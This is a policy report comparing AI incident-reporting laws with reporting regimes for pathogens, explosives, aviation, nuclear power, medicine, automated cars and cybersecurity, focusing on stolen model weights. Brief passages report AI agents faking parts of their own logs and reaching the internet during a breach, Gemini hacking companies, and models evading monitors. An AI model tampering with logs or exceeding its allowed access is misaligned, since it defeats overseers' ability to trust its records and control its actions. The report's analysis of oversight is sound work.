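Laboratories can discover losses by counting their stock, but counting files would not reveal that someone had copied an AI model. The select agent rules require an inventory that records how many vials of each pathogen a laboratory acquired, where it stores them, and who moved them and when. For toxins, the laboratory must also track the amount remaining.

Theft is harder to notice with pathogens than with dynamite, because someone can take a drop from a vial and grow it elsewhere without changing the number of vials. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from an army scientist who had authorised access to the bacteria, but it did not trace him through a missing vial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove the source. The absence of reported thefts in 2024 is therefore only modest evidence that there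 were none.

Access records are more useful than counting in such cases. Laboratories must record everyone who enters a room containing select agents, with the date and time, and must explain any discrepancies in writing. A developer could similarly log each time someone opens its weights, copies them or moves them off protected machines.

With such a log, "loss" of weights could sensibly mean access or copying that the developer can't explain. Under a rule modelled on the laboratory one, if an intruder deleted part of the log, the developer would have to report immediately because it couldn't account for what happened to the weights.

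Such reporting rules also produce false alarms. Eight of the nine laboratory losses in 2024 were problems with records, and an AI company that routinely copies its weights between thousands of machines might make such mistakes more often. To reduce these false alarms, a law could cover only unexplained transfers out of the protected machines and unauthorised access to them. Like the exemption for inventory differences, this limit would leave some room for a thief who took a little at a time.

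### Licences and inspections

Regulators in these industries also know where the material is. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered to hold select agents, and 8,902 people had permission to handle them after an FBI records check. The programme refused access to 18 people that year and carried out 196 inspections. Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any relevant records, so they could discover a concealed loss by comparing the contents of a laboratory's freezer with its inventory.

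Under the state AI laws, a company doesn't need a licence to train a frontier model, and officials don't make surprise visits to check who has accessed the weights. If a developer doesn't report a theft, the state may have no other way to find out. Illinois's independent audits could help if the auditors examined access logs, but an audit announced months in advance is easier to prepare for than a surprise inspection.

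Reporting can work without licences. In 2024, laboratories that were not registered with the Federal Select Agent Program sent 190 of the 273 reports of releases. These laboratories may handle a patient's sample before learning that it contains a dangerous pathogen. The explosives rule also applies to anyone with a stock of explosives, licensed or not.

This is only partly encouraging for AI. A hospital laboratory whose staff have been exposed has its own reasons to call for help. The unregistered laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people after the 2024 releases. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no sick employees to look after, and it may avoid reporting the theft to protect its share price.

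It is less clear who must report a theft when another company holds the material. A transport company that discovers a theft of explosives must report it to ATF itself. But a supplier must report missing controlled drugs even if they disappeared from a hired carrier's lorry.

The same problem arises when a developer keeps weights on a cloud company's servers. The state laws require the developer to report a theft, as the drug rules require the supplier to, but the cloud company might notice the intruder first. Requiring both to report, as the explosives rule would, seems safer for weights. The government might receive two reports of one theft, but that is a minor problem compared with receiving none because each company assumed the other had reported it.

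### When recovery proves little

Once police recover a stolen crate of dynamite, the thief can no longer use it, but police who recover a drive of stolen model weights can't be sure there are no other copies. The NRC's 30-day rule would therefore be a poor template for reporting stolen weights. A developer that got the drive back on the twentieth day would have nothing to report, even if the thief had already copied the weights.

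The select agent rule is a much better model because it requires a report whether or not the laboratory recovers the material. Requiring developers to report a recovery separately, as the shipment rule does, would also be useful because investigators could examine the drive for signs of copying and other developers could learn whether the thief was still at large.

The select agent and explosives rules both require the holder to report thefts to law enforcement and a specialist agency. The same requirement would suit model weights, since the police could pursue the thief while an agency with AI expertise assessed what the stolen model could do.

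### Which models to cover

The physical rules also differ in how they decide what is dangerous enough to report. The NRC sets its threshold at a multiple of a reference quantity, which suits radioactive material because more of the same substance generally means more radiation. Quantity is a poor measure of the danger posed by stolen model weights. Unlike half a crate of dynamite, half a model's weights usually won't work, and a small file containing a new model could be more dangerous than a much larger file containing an old one.

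A list like the one for select agents would suit models better. Officials can revise that list and last did so in January 2025. A laboratory can also ask them to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent version of a toxin, and they publish each exclusion so that other laboratories can use it. APHIS did not grant the only new request it received in 2024, which was for a strain of African swine fever virus.

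A similar process could answer the objection that many stolen models will soon be no better than freely available ones. Developers would have to report the theft of any frontier model's weights unless an agency had agreed that the model no longer posed a special danger, perhaps because an equally capable open-weight model was available. Developers would have to seek this agreement before any theft, when they would have less reason to understate the model's abilities.

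## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine, cars and computer security report accidents

The rules on stolen pathogens and explosives exist mostly so that someone can look for what is missing. Accident reports are also meant to prevent future accidents, and several industries have collected them long enough for there to be some evidence of whether they do.

In their 2025 study, Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices that its designers made:

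- whether its goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable for them;
- who sends the reports and who receives them;
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights;
- how far a danger must develop before anyone reports it;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what happens afterwards, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking action against it.

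The fourth choice, which events to report, has four possible answers. A wet floor is a hazard. Once people walk on it, it becomes what Wei and Heim call a situation. If a man slips and catches the handrail, that is a near miss, and if he breaks his hip, it is a harm event. California's AI law created a mandatory, confidential system that mostly requires reports only after a harm event.

Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. An agency has to promise not to punish pilots if it wants them to admit misreading an instrument, but it needs names and the power to demand records if it wants to punish careless airlines. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one goal. In the industries they studied, regulators usually run the mandatory systems, which mostly cover serious harm, while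 agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the systems meant for learning.

Their study deliberately excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so its advice on AI applies more directly to misuse and loss of control than to theft of model weights.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, people in the field could voluntarily report others, and members of the public could report what they had seen. The paper argues that each channel misses too much by itself. A national standard would set the minimum contents of a report so that researchers could compare reports, and an independent board would investigate the most serious cases.

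Its most striking evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. These figures overstate the difference, because the voluntary system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, while New York counted a wider range of events. But voluntary reporting has also attracted few hospitals elsewhere. A federal network for sharing patient safety reports had 103 registered providers, while the country had 6,129 hospitals.

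The public channel would probably miss many incidents too. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency.

### Five industries and their deadlines

| System | What starts the clock | First notice | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accidents (US) | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or certain listed failures | Immediately | 10 days after an accident |
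| Nuclear plants (US) | An emergency, forced shutdown or loss of a safety function, among others | 1, 4 or 8 hours | 60 days |
| Drugs (US manufacturers) | A reaction that is both serious and unexpected | 15 days | When new information arrives |
| Medical devices (US manufacturers) | Death, serious injury or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | When new information arrives |
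| Automated cars (US) | A crash with listed consequences while the system was in use or shortly after | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | When important new information arrives |
| Critical infrastructure (US, rule not final) | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | When important new information arrives |
| Essential services (EU) | A significant cyber incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | One month |

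### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's pilots.

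Airlines in the United States must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that collects the wreckage and flight recorders, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB can't fine an airline or order it to do anything. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to take part in investigations because of this and because they have the chance to see what the investigators find.

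After the TWA crash, the government added a confidential system for reporting mistakes that had not yet killed anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots, so NASA, which doesn't regulate anyone, runs the system on the FAA's behalf. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter for details before they remove names, add the report to a public database and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

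A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA finds that he broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if:

- he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation in the previous five years.

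A pilot who strays into restricted airspace has a good reason to report it within days, because the FAA may have seen him on radar and reporting can give him immunity from penalties. The FAA also can't use his report against him, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. Exceptions to the immunity prevent reckless pilots from protecting themselves just by filing a report.

The US rail regulator copied this system, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted recipient was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

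### Nuclear power

The operator of an American nuclear plant telephones the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of less urgent events. The operator then submits a written report describing the causes, any similar events at the plant and what it has done to prevent another.

The NRC then uses some of these reports to calculate how close a plant came to an accident. Suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators was broken for a month and nobody was hurt. Analysts estimate the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged in that month. With invented figures, there might have been a 1 in 200 chance of losing power from outside, a 1 in 50 chance that the second generator would then fail, and a 1 in 10 chance that the staff could not restore power in time:

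1/200 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

The NRC calls an event a "precursor" if this figure is at least one in a million, so the broken generator would easily qualify. The NRC has to calculate each later probability given that the earlier failures have happened, because a storm that cuts the power lines might also damage the generator. The method lets the NRC rank events that harmed nobody by how worrying they are.

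Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event was. The scale runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was rated 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima were rated 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency asks countries to report events at level 2 or above to it within 24 hours.

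### Medicine

Manufacturers send most of the reports about medical products in the United States. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device makers account for 90% of reports in the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) central database. Hospitals must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death linked to a device. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

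The medical device rules require manufacturers to report some near misses. For example, if an infusion pump delivers ten times the intended dose during a test with no patient attached, the manufacturer must report the fault if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year and can't investigate each one. A single report also rarely proves that a device caused harm, because sick people suffer new problems for many reasons. The agency's analysts therefore look for patterns, such as a kind of injury that appears more often with one product than with similar products. They may then ask for more data, change the warnings on the label or press the manufacturer for a recall.

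### Automated cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has required car companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert.

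A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the crash involved an automated driving system, the company must also report it within five days if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in some cases when it doesn't.

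A company has to report a crash if its software was in use, or someone tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before impact. It doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash. It also can't wait to verify the facts, because the reporting deadline starts running when it receives a customer's complaint or learns of the crash from a newspaper story. This rule is much easier to apply than the theft clause in the state AI laws, which requires a link between stolen weights and an injury that may happen months later.

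The 2025 amendment relaxed the deadlines, which had given companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also phoned the agency about notable crashes before submitting the form. NHTSA kept the five-day deadline because evidence might disappear if it waited longer.

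It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, after finding that duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. This is a reason not to require both a developer and its cloud provider to report stolen weights, though such thefts would be rare enough to make duplicates less of a nuisance. A third change ended the monthly notices in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report. This reduced paperwork, but a company that reports nothing may now have had no crashes or may have forgotten to report them.

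NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates, from roughly 110 companies. It estimates two hours of work per report, at a total labour cost of about $2.4 million a year. When the agency proposed in 2026 to extend the order, it received fourteen comments. Most supported the extension, and the agency left the rules unchanged.

The order clearly gave the government more information. From 2016 to 2021, according to Dixon and Frase, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. Between July 2021 and May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation. The figures don't show a twelvefold improvement, because investigating a crash takes much more work than receiving a report, and more of these cars were on the road by the later period.

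Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. After 36 days, the penalty for one late report could exceed California's $1 million maximum for an unreported AI incident.

### Computer security

The United States long relied on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily. That approach changed in 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the change to attacks such as SolarWinds, in which intruders reached government agencies through widely used software, and Colonial Pipeline, in which ransomware led a company to shut down a major fuel pipeline.

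More than four years later, its main duties were still not in force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other reporting duties. In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

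Once the rule takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, while investigators may still be able to trace the money.

Some businesses already have other federal reporting duties. Banks must notify their regulator of serious incidents within 36 hours, and federally insured credit unions within 72. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates, and note that this makes the data harder to combine.

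The EU's NIS2 directive covers essential services such as energy, transport, healthcare and digital infrastructure. An organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. It adds a first assessment of severity within 72 hours, and a final report with the probable cause is due a month after that. The authority receiving the early warning should reply with initial feedback within 24 hours if possible, so the organisation gets some help in return for reporting.

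NIS2 also differs from the AI Act in what it counts as significant. An incident qualifies if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The European Commission's 2024 rules for cloud providers and some other digital businesses also cover incidents that could lead to the theft of the provider's own trade secrets. A company that sells cloud services in Europe and also develops frontier models might therefore have to report a theft of its weights within a day, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that doesn't provide any of the listed services would have no such duty.

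### How much goes unreported

The longest record of under-reporting comes from medicine. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress later required hospitals to report serious cases, but under-reporting continued. A 2012 report by the Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general found that hospitals' own incident systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed hospitalised Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised that the harm they saw was reportable.

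The figures for drugs are similar. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that reporting systems typically missed about 94% of adverse reactions. Reporting of serious reactions was somewhat better but still poor.

Device reports can also come too late. Power morcellators, tools that cut up tissue during keyhole surgery, can spread a hidden cancer through the abdomen. The FDA first allowed them on the market in 1991 but didn't receive a report of this harm until December 2013. Surgeons may not have connected a patient's later cancer with the tool, much as an AI developer might not connect a poisoning with an account it had closed.

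Companies sometimes leave facts they know out of their reports. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise did not mention the dragging in either its one-day or its ten-day report. NHTSA discovered the omission from video it had requested, and asserted in a later agreement with Cruise that the company had known about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November.

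Chapman's *NHTSA* (2024), an Associated Press report, put the resulting civil penalty at $1.5 million. Cruise also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). A report filed on time could still be dishonest, so the regulator needed the power to ask for the original evidence.

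In September 2025, NHTSA told the carmaker Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

Even honest companies can report only the incidents they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers whose cars transmit detailed data learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer reports. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. The published totals also aren't adjusted for miles driven. Ranking AI developers by number of reported incidents would have the same faults.

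Vague or badly drafted rules make reporting worse. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Some companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records, leaving them less to report.

But voluntary systems can capture most incidents. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's largely voluntary system received reports of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Few people feel guilty about these collisions, and they usually leave physical evidence.

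### Whether reports led to fixes

The clearest success of accident reporting is probably the withdrawal of the RotaShield vaccine. American doctors began giving it to infants in 1998 to protect against a common cause of severe diarrhoea. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Health officials suspended the recommendation that month, a further study confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Officials could act on incomplete reports because the injury was unusual and there had been signs of it in earlier trials, so they knew what to look for.

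The evidence from New York's hospitals is weaker. Dixon and Frase say mandatory reports led to new procedures in 2001 to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but both years came after the new procedures, and the numbers are small. If the true risk had been the same in both years and the errors were independent, there would still have been about a 14% chance that 17 or fewer of the 42 errors fell in 2003.

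Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars a month after the San Francisco crash and updated their software. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it listed the crash reports it had used and noted that the recall was meant to correct how the cars behaved after a collision, and that Cruise had since gone out of business. But Cruise had withheld the most important fact from its first reports, so the video contributed more to the fix than the reports did.

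The best evidence that mandatory reporting has a measurable benefit comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to tell the state attorney general about breaches. In states that closed the encryption loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to file a report. If so, the benefit came more from deterrence than from what anyone learned from the reports.

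The Three Mile Island accident shows how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months later, they made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, and about half the core melted.

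The second disaster happened within aviation's much-admired system, when a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. On 85 of them, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data, but nobody had put it together and moved the helicopter route.

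### Whether reporting made flying safer

American airlines became much safer after the 1970s, and supporters of incident reporting often cite them as proof that it works. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group that studies accident and incident data, says its work helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

It is hard to know how much of that came from reports. Over the same decades, airlines also bought more reliable engines, trained crews in better simulators and installed systems that warn pilots of terrain and other aircraft. The 1974 TWA crash, for example, led the government both to create the confidential reporting system and to require ground-warning equipment in airliners. Crashes of that kind then became less common, but no airline industry had adopted only one of the two measures, so researchers had no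 comparison.

A rise in reports doesn't show whether reporting made flying safer, since it might mean that there was more danger or that people trusted the reporting system more. Reporting very probably helped, because engineers have to know about a fault before they can fix it. But the airline record isn't enough to estimate how many lives reporting saved, and it is even less adequate for predicting what reporting would do for AI.

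### How AI differs

These systems worked best where similar events kept happening. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports, so one crew's mistake helps predict another's. Loss of control in AI is comparable, since a developer may run the same model millions of times. Model theft and catastrophic misuse are much rarer, and they involve people who change their methods once they know what defenders have learned. Reports of these events may therefore be more useful for warning others than for compiling statistics.

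Investigators in the older industries also largely agree on how to find a cause. The NRC can calculate a precursor's danger because engineers know which pumps and valves stand between a fault and a meltdown. Nobody can yet estimate this way how likely a model that evades one monitor is to evade the next. Wei and Heim find that AI has no agreed way to classify or investigate incidents. Computer security is still working on a similar problem. In November 2026, CISA added standard terms for attackers' methods to its reporting form so it could connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated.

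AI has some advantages over these industries in responding to incidents. A handful of developers is far easier to reach than 6,129 hospitals, and each developer can update a model for all its customers at once. Developers also keep detailed records, but these can be easier to tamper with than a flight recorder. Some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs during the Hugging Face breach. These advantages don't help with a stolen copy of a model, because the developer can't update it or record its use.

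No independent agency has a standing duty to investigate AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates plane crashes. METR produced a useful account of the Hugging Face breach, but METR has no legal power to demand records and depends on developers for access.

The immunity that works for pilots would also be worth less to AI developers. A pilot reports because the FAA could otherwise suspend the licence he needs for his job. An AI engineer has no such licence, and a developer doesn't need one to train a model. A state could promise not to fine a company that reported, but the maximum fine is $1 million and a lawsuit might cost far more, so the promise wouldn't change many decisions. Wei and Heim also doubt that the aviation model would transfer, because AI companies compete fiercely, already hold back technical information, and have almost none of the labour unions that help the FAA run some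 of its other reporting programmes.

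## Deadlines, recipients, confidentiality and investigation

After legislators decide which AI incidents developers must report, they still have to decide how soon a report is due, what it must contain, who receives it, who else may read it and what happens afterwards. Even if the law defines reportable incidents well, a report of a stolen model is of little use if it arrives two weeks after the theft, leaves out the model's name and goes to an office that can't pursue the thief.

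### Deadlines

| Source of the deadline | Kind of event | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
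| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| White House task force (no statute) | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately |

The EU's AI Act itself requires a report only "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the code has no fixed deadline.

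The code allows five days to report a stolen model but ten to report a death. A plausible reason is that a warning about a theft can still protect other developers and possible victims, while a report of a death mostly helps officials work out what happened.

California's 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. A theft triggers it only if somebody has been injured and more people are in immediate danger. The urgent report goes to the police or another suitable authority, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. The report to that office is still due within 15 days, so the office could learn of an emergency two weeks after the police do.

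When a report is due also depends on what counts as discovering an incident. In May, before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team saw an agent getting onto the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about it. If an engineer's observation counts as the company's discovery, the deadline arrives weeks earlier than if a manager must first reach a conclusion. California's statute doesn't settle this. New York's "reasonable belief" test helps a little because it depends on the facts a company has learned, but it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

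Without a deadline, companies disclose incidents at very different speeds. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and Fischer and Presta note that it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### A short notice, then a full account

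A two-stage report avoids most of the conflict between speed and accuracy. The developer sends a few lines immediately and a full explanation when it has one, as laboratories already do when a pathogen goes missing.

Under the EU code, a developer that discovers a theft of weights on Monday 1 March 2027 must submit its first report by Saturday 6 March. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, so the first update is due by 3 April. It must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

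It is hard to say when a model theft is resolved. The developer might consider it resolved once it has expelled the intruder and closed the way in, even though the thief still has the model. If the theft counts as resolved only when the thief no longer has the model, the developer would have to keep filing updates for years with nothing to report. It would be better to make the final report on a theft due when the developer finishes its investigation, and to require a further notice if the stolen copy turns up.

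California requires only one report per incident. A developer that learns more later "may" amend it but doesn't have to. If it reports a theft on day 15 and finds on day 20 that the weights are on a server in another country, the law doesn't require it to report that discovery.

An honest and reasonable mistake in a hurried first notice should not violate California's law. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances.

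### What a report has to contain

California's four-item form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March, and a buyer uses them to injure a man in November. The developer could comply by reporting only that an unauthorised party copied the weights of one of its frontier models on 3 March, that a person suffered a bodily injury as a result, and that the incident was not associated with internal use. The office would not learn which model was stolen, where the copy went or how the thief got in.

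In November 2025, the European Commission published a longer template based on the code of practice. The table compares both forms against questions an investigator would probably ask.

| Question | California's form | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | One date | Start and end dates |
| Which model was involved? | Not specifically asked | Asked |
| What dangerous things can the model do? | Not asked | Not asked |
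| How did the incident unfold? | A short statement | The chain of events |
| Where did a stolen copy go? | Not asked | Only as part of the chain of events |
| What did a misuser ask, and how did the safeguards fail? | Not asked | Asked, as part of the root cause |
| Who is the misuser or thief? | Not asked | Not asked |
| What has the developer done about it? | Not asked | Asked |
| What should officials do? | Not asked | Asked |
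| Have there been related near misses? | Not asked | Asked |

The EU template suits misuse better than theft. Its question about root causes concerns the outputs that led to the incident and the requests that produced them, but someone can copy a model off a server without the model producing any outputs.

Neither form includes a question about what a stolen model can do, which largely determines how worried officials should be. The AI Office may already know, because developers that sign the code give it a report on each model's risks around the time of release. It may have no such report for an unreleased model, whose theft could be the most dangerous.

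Neither form asks for a suspect's identity either. This omission is defensible because an AI regulator has little use for a customer's name and address, and police can get them from the company. But the police must first know about the incident. California's law requires a developer to contact them or a similar authority only when there is the imminent danger that triggers the 24-hour rule.

A first notice of theft could be far more useful than California's form and nearly as short. It would need to include the model's name, its most dangerous abilities, when and how it was copied, where the data appeared to go, and the phone number of an engineer who could answer questions.

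### State offices and the EU's AI Office

California takes reports through an online portal. According to the California Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal is under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which handles threats to computer networks. The center is a sensible recipient for a report of stolen weights, but it would have to pass a report about a customer who seems to be growing a pathogen to someone who understood it.

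The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. These concerns are reasonable, but they could lead a cautious official to hold back a report that the FBI needs the same day.

New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department therefore has experience with short deadlines and with companies reluctant to report, but less with model weights or biology.

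Of these recipients, only the EU's AI Office works mainly on AI. It can demand documents, but it has no police force or intelligence service. An American developer that suspected a foreign spy might also hesitate to send a European regulator details that the US government considered sensitive.

One theft that injured someone could require five reports: one each to California, New York and the AI Office, and one to each of two recipients in Illinois. The deadlines would be three, five and fifteen days. The recipients could reduce the work by accepting a common form, which would also make it easier to see that the reports described the same theft.

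All of these offices depend heavily on what frontier developers tell them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's rules by calling for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that a publicly available model running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No frontier developer would be monitoring such a worm, so the first person to notice it would probably be a victim. California lets members of the public file reports, which partly addresses this problem if someone reads them.

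### The case for federal handling of state-sponsored theft

If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, a state emergency office can do very little, because espionage investigations, sanctions and export controls are federal work. A federal agency can also share information with a developer's cleared staff that it could not safely share with a state official who lacks clearance.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a mandatory national system on these grounds. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and riskier life-science research. Before releasing a model, a developer would prepare a "national security case", an argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would report incidents to a government agency, which would help revise the developer's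 safety and security procedures.

The proposal covers models only after deployment. It would need to cover them earlier to deal properly with theft, because a spy might well prefer a model that has not been released.

Federal handling has disadvantages too. Intelligence agencies are good at keeping secrets but may be slow to warn a hospital or a rival developer. The federal government also buys AI models and competes with the states over who should regulate them, so its officials may have reasons unrelated to the theft to treat a company gently or harshly. Sending theft reports to the FBI and a copy to the state would reduce these problems, but the report could then leak from one more place.

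### How California could accept a federal rule

California's legislators expected federal rules to arrive, so they let the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.

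A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. Once it has, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the state's rules, and failing to meet it breaks California law.

Because the office can designate guidance, voluntary federal guidance could become binding in California on any company that chose to follow it, with state penalties that the federal government had left out. But if every developer chose a federal route that sent no copies to the state, California might have nothing to put in its annual summaries.

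The office does not appear to have designated anything yet. The most obvious candidate would be a federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from the bill's discussion draft to its introduction, which is unusually fast for Congress.

### The White House process

The Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's task force on AI (which the administration calls "super intelligence"), announced on 9 October 2026 that companies must disclose incidents immediately. It then began designing a way for them to do so.

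The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day period for its work, which would end around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, was assigned to design the reporting process. Hoefer says it is meant to be broad enough to include breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It could therefore cover both theft and some misuse, and a defence official is a suitable recipient for reports of foreign spying. But his department also uses AI models, so it has a stake in the companies, which a separate safety agency would not have.

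The process is not binding in the way a statute is. The October statement warned that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Curi and colleagues reported, but it named no penalty. The accord the companies signed in September is also nonbinding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that on 3 December the task force and company leaders set dates for four of the accord's goals. One was to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

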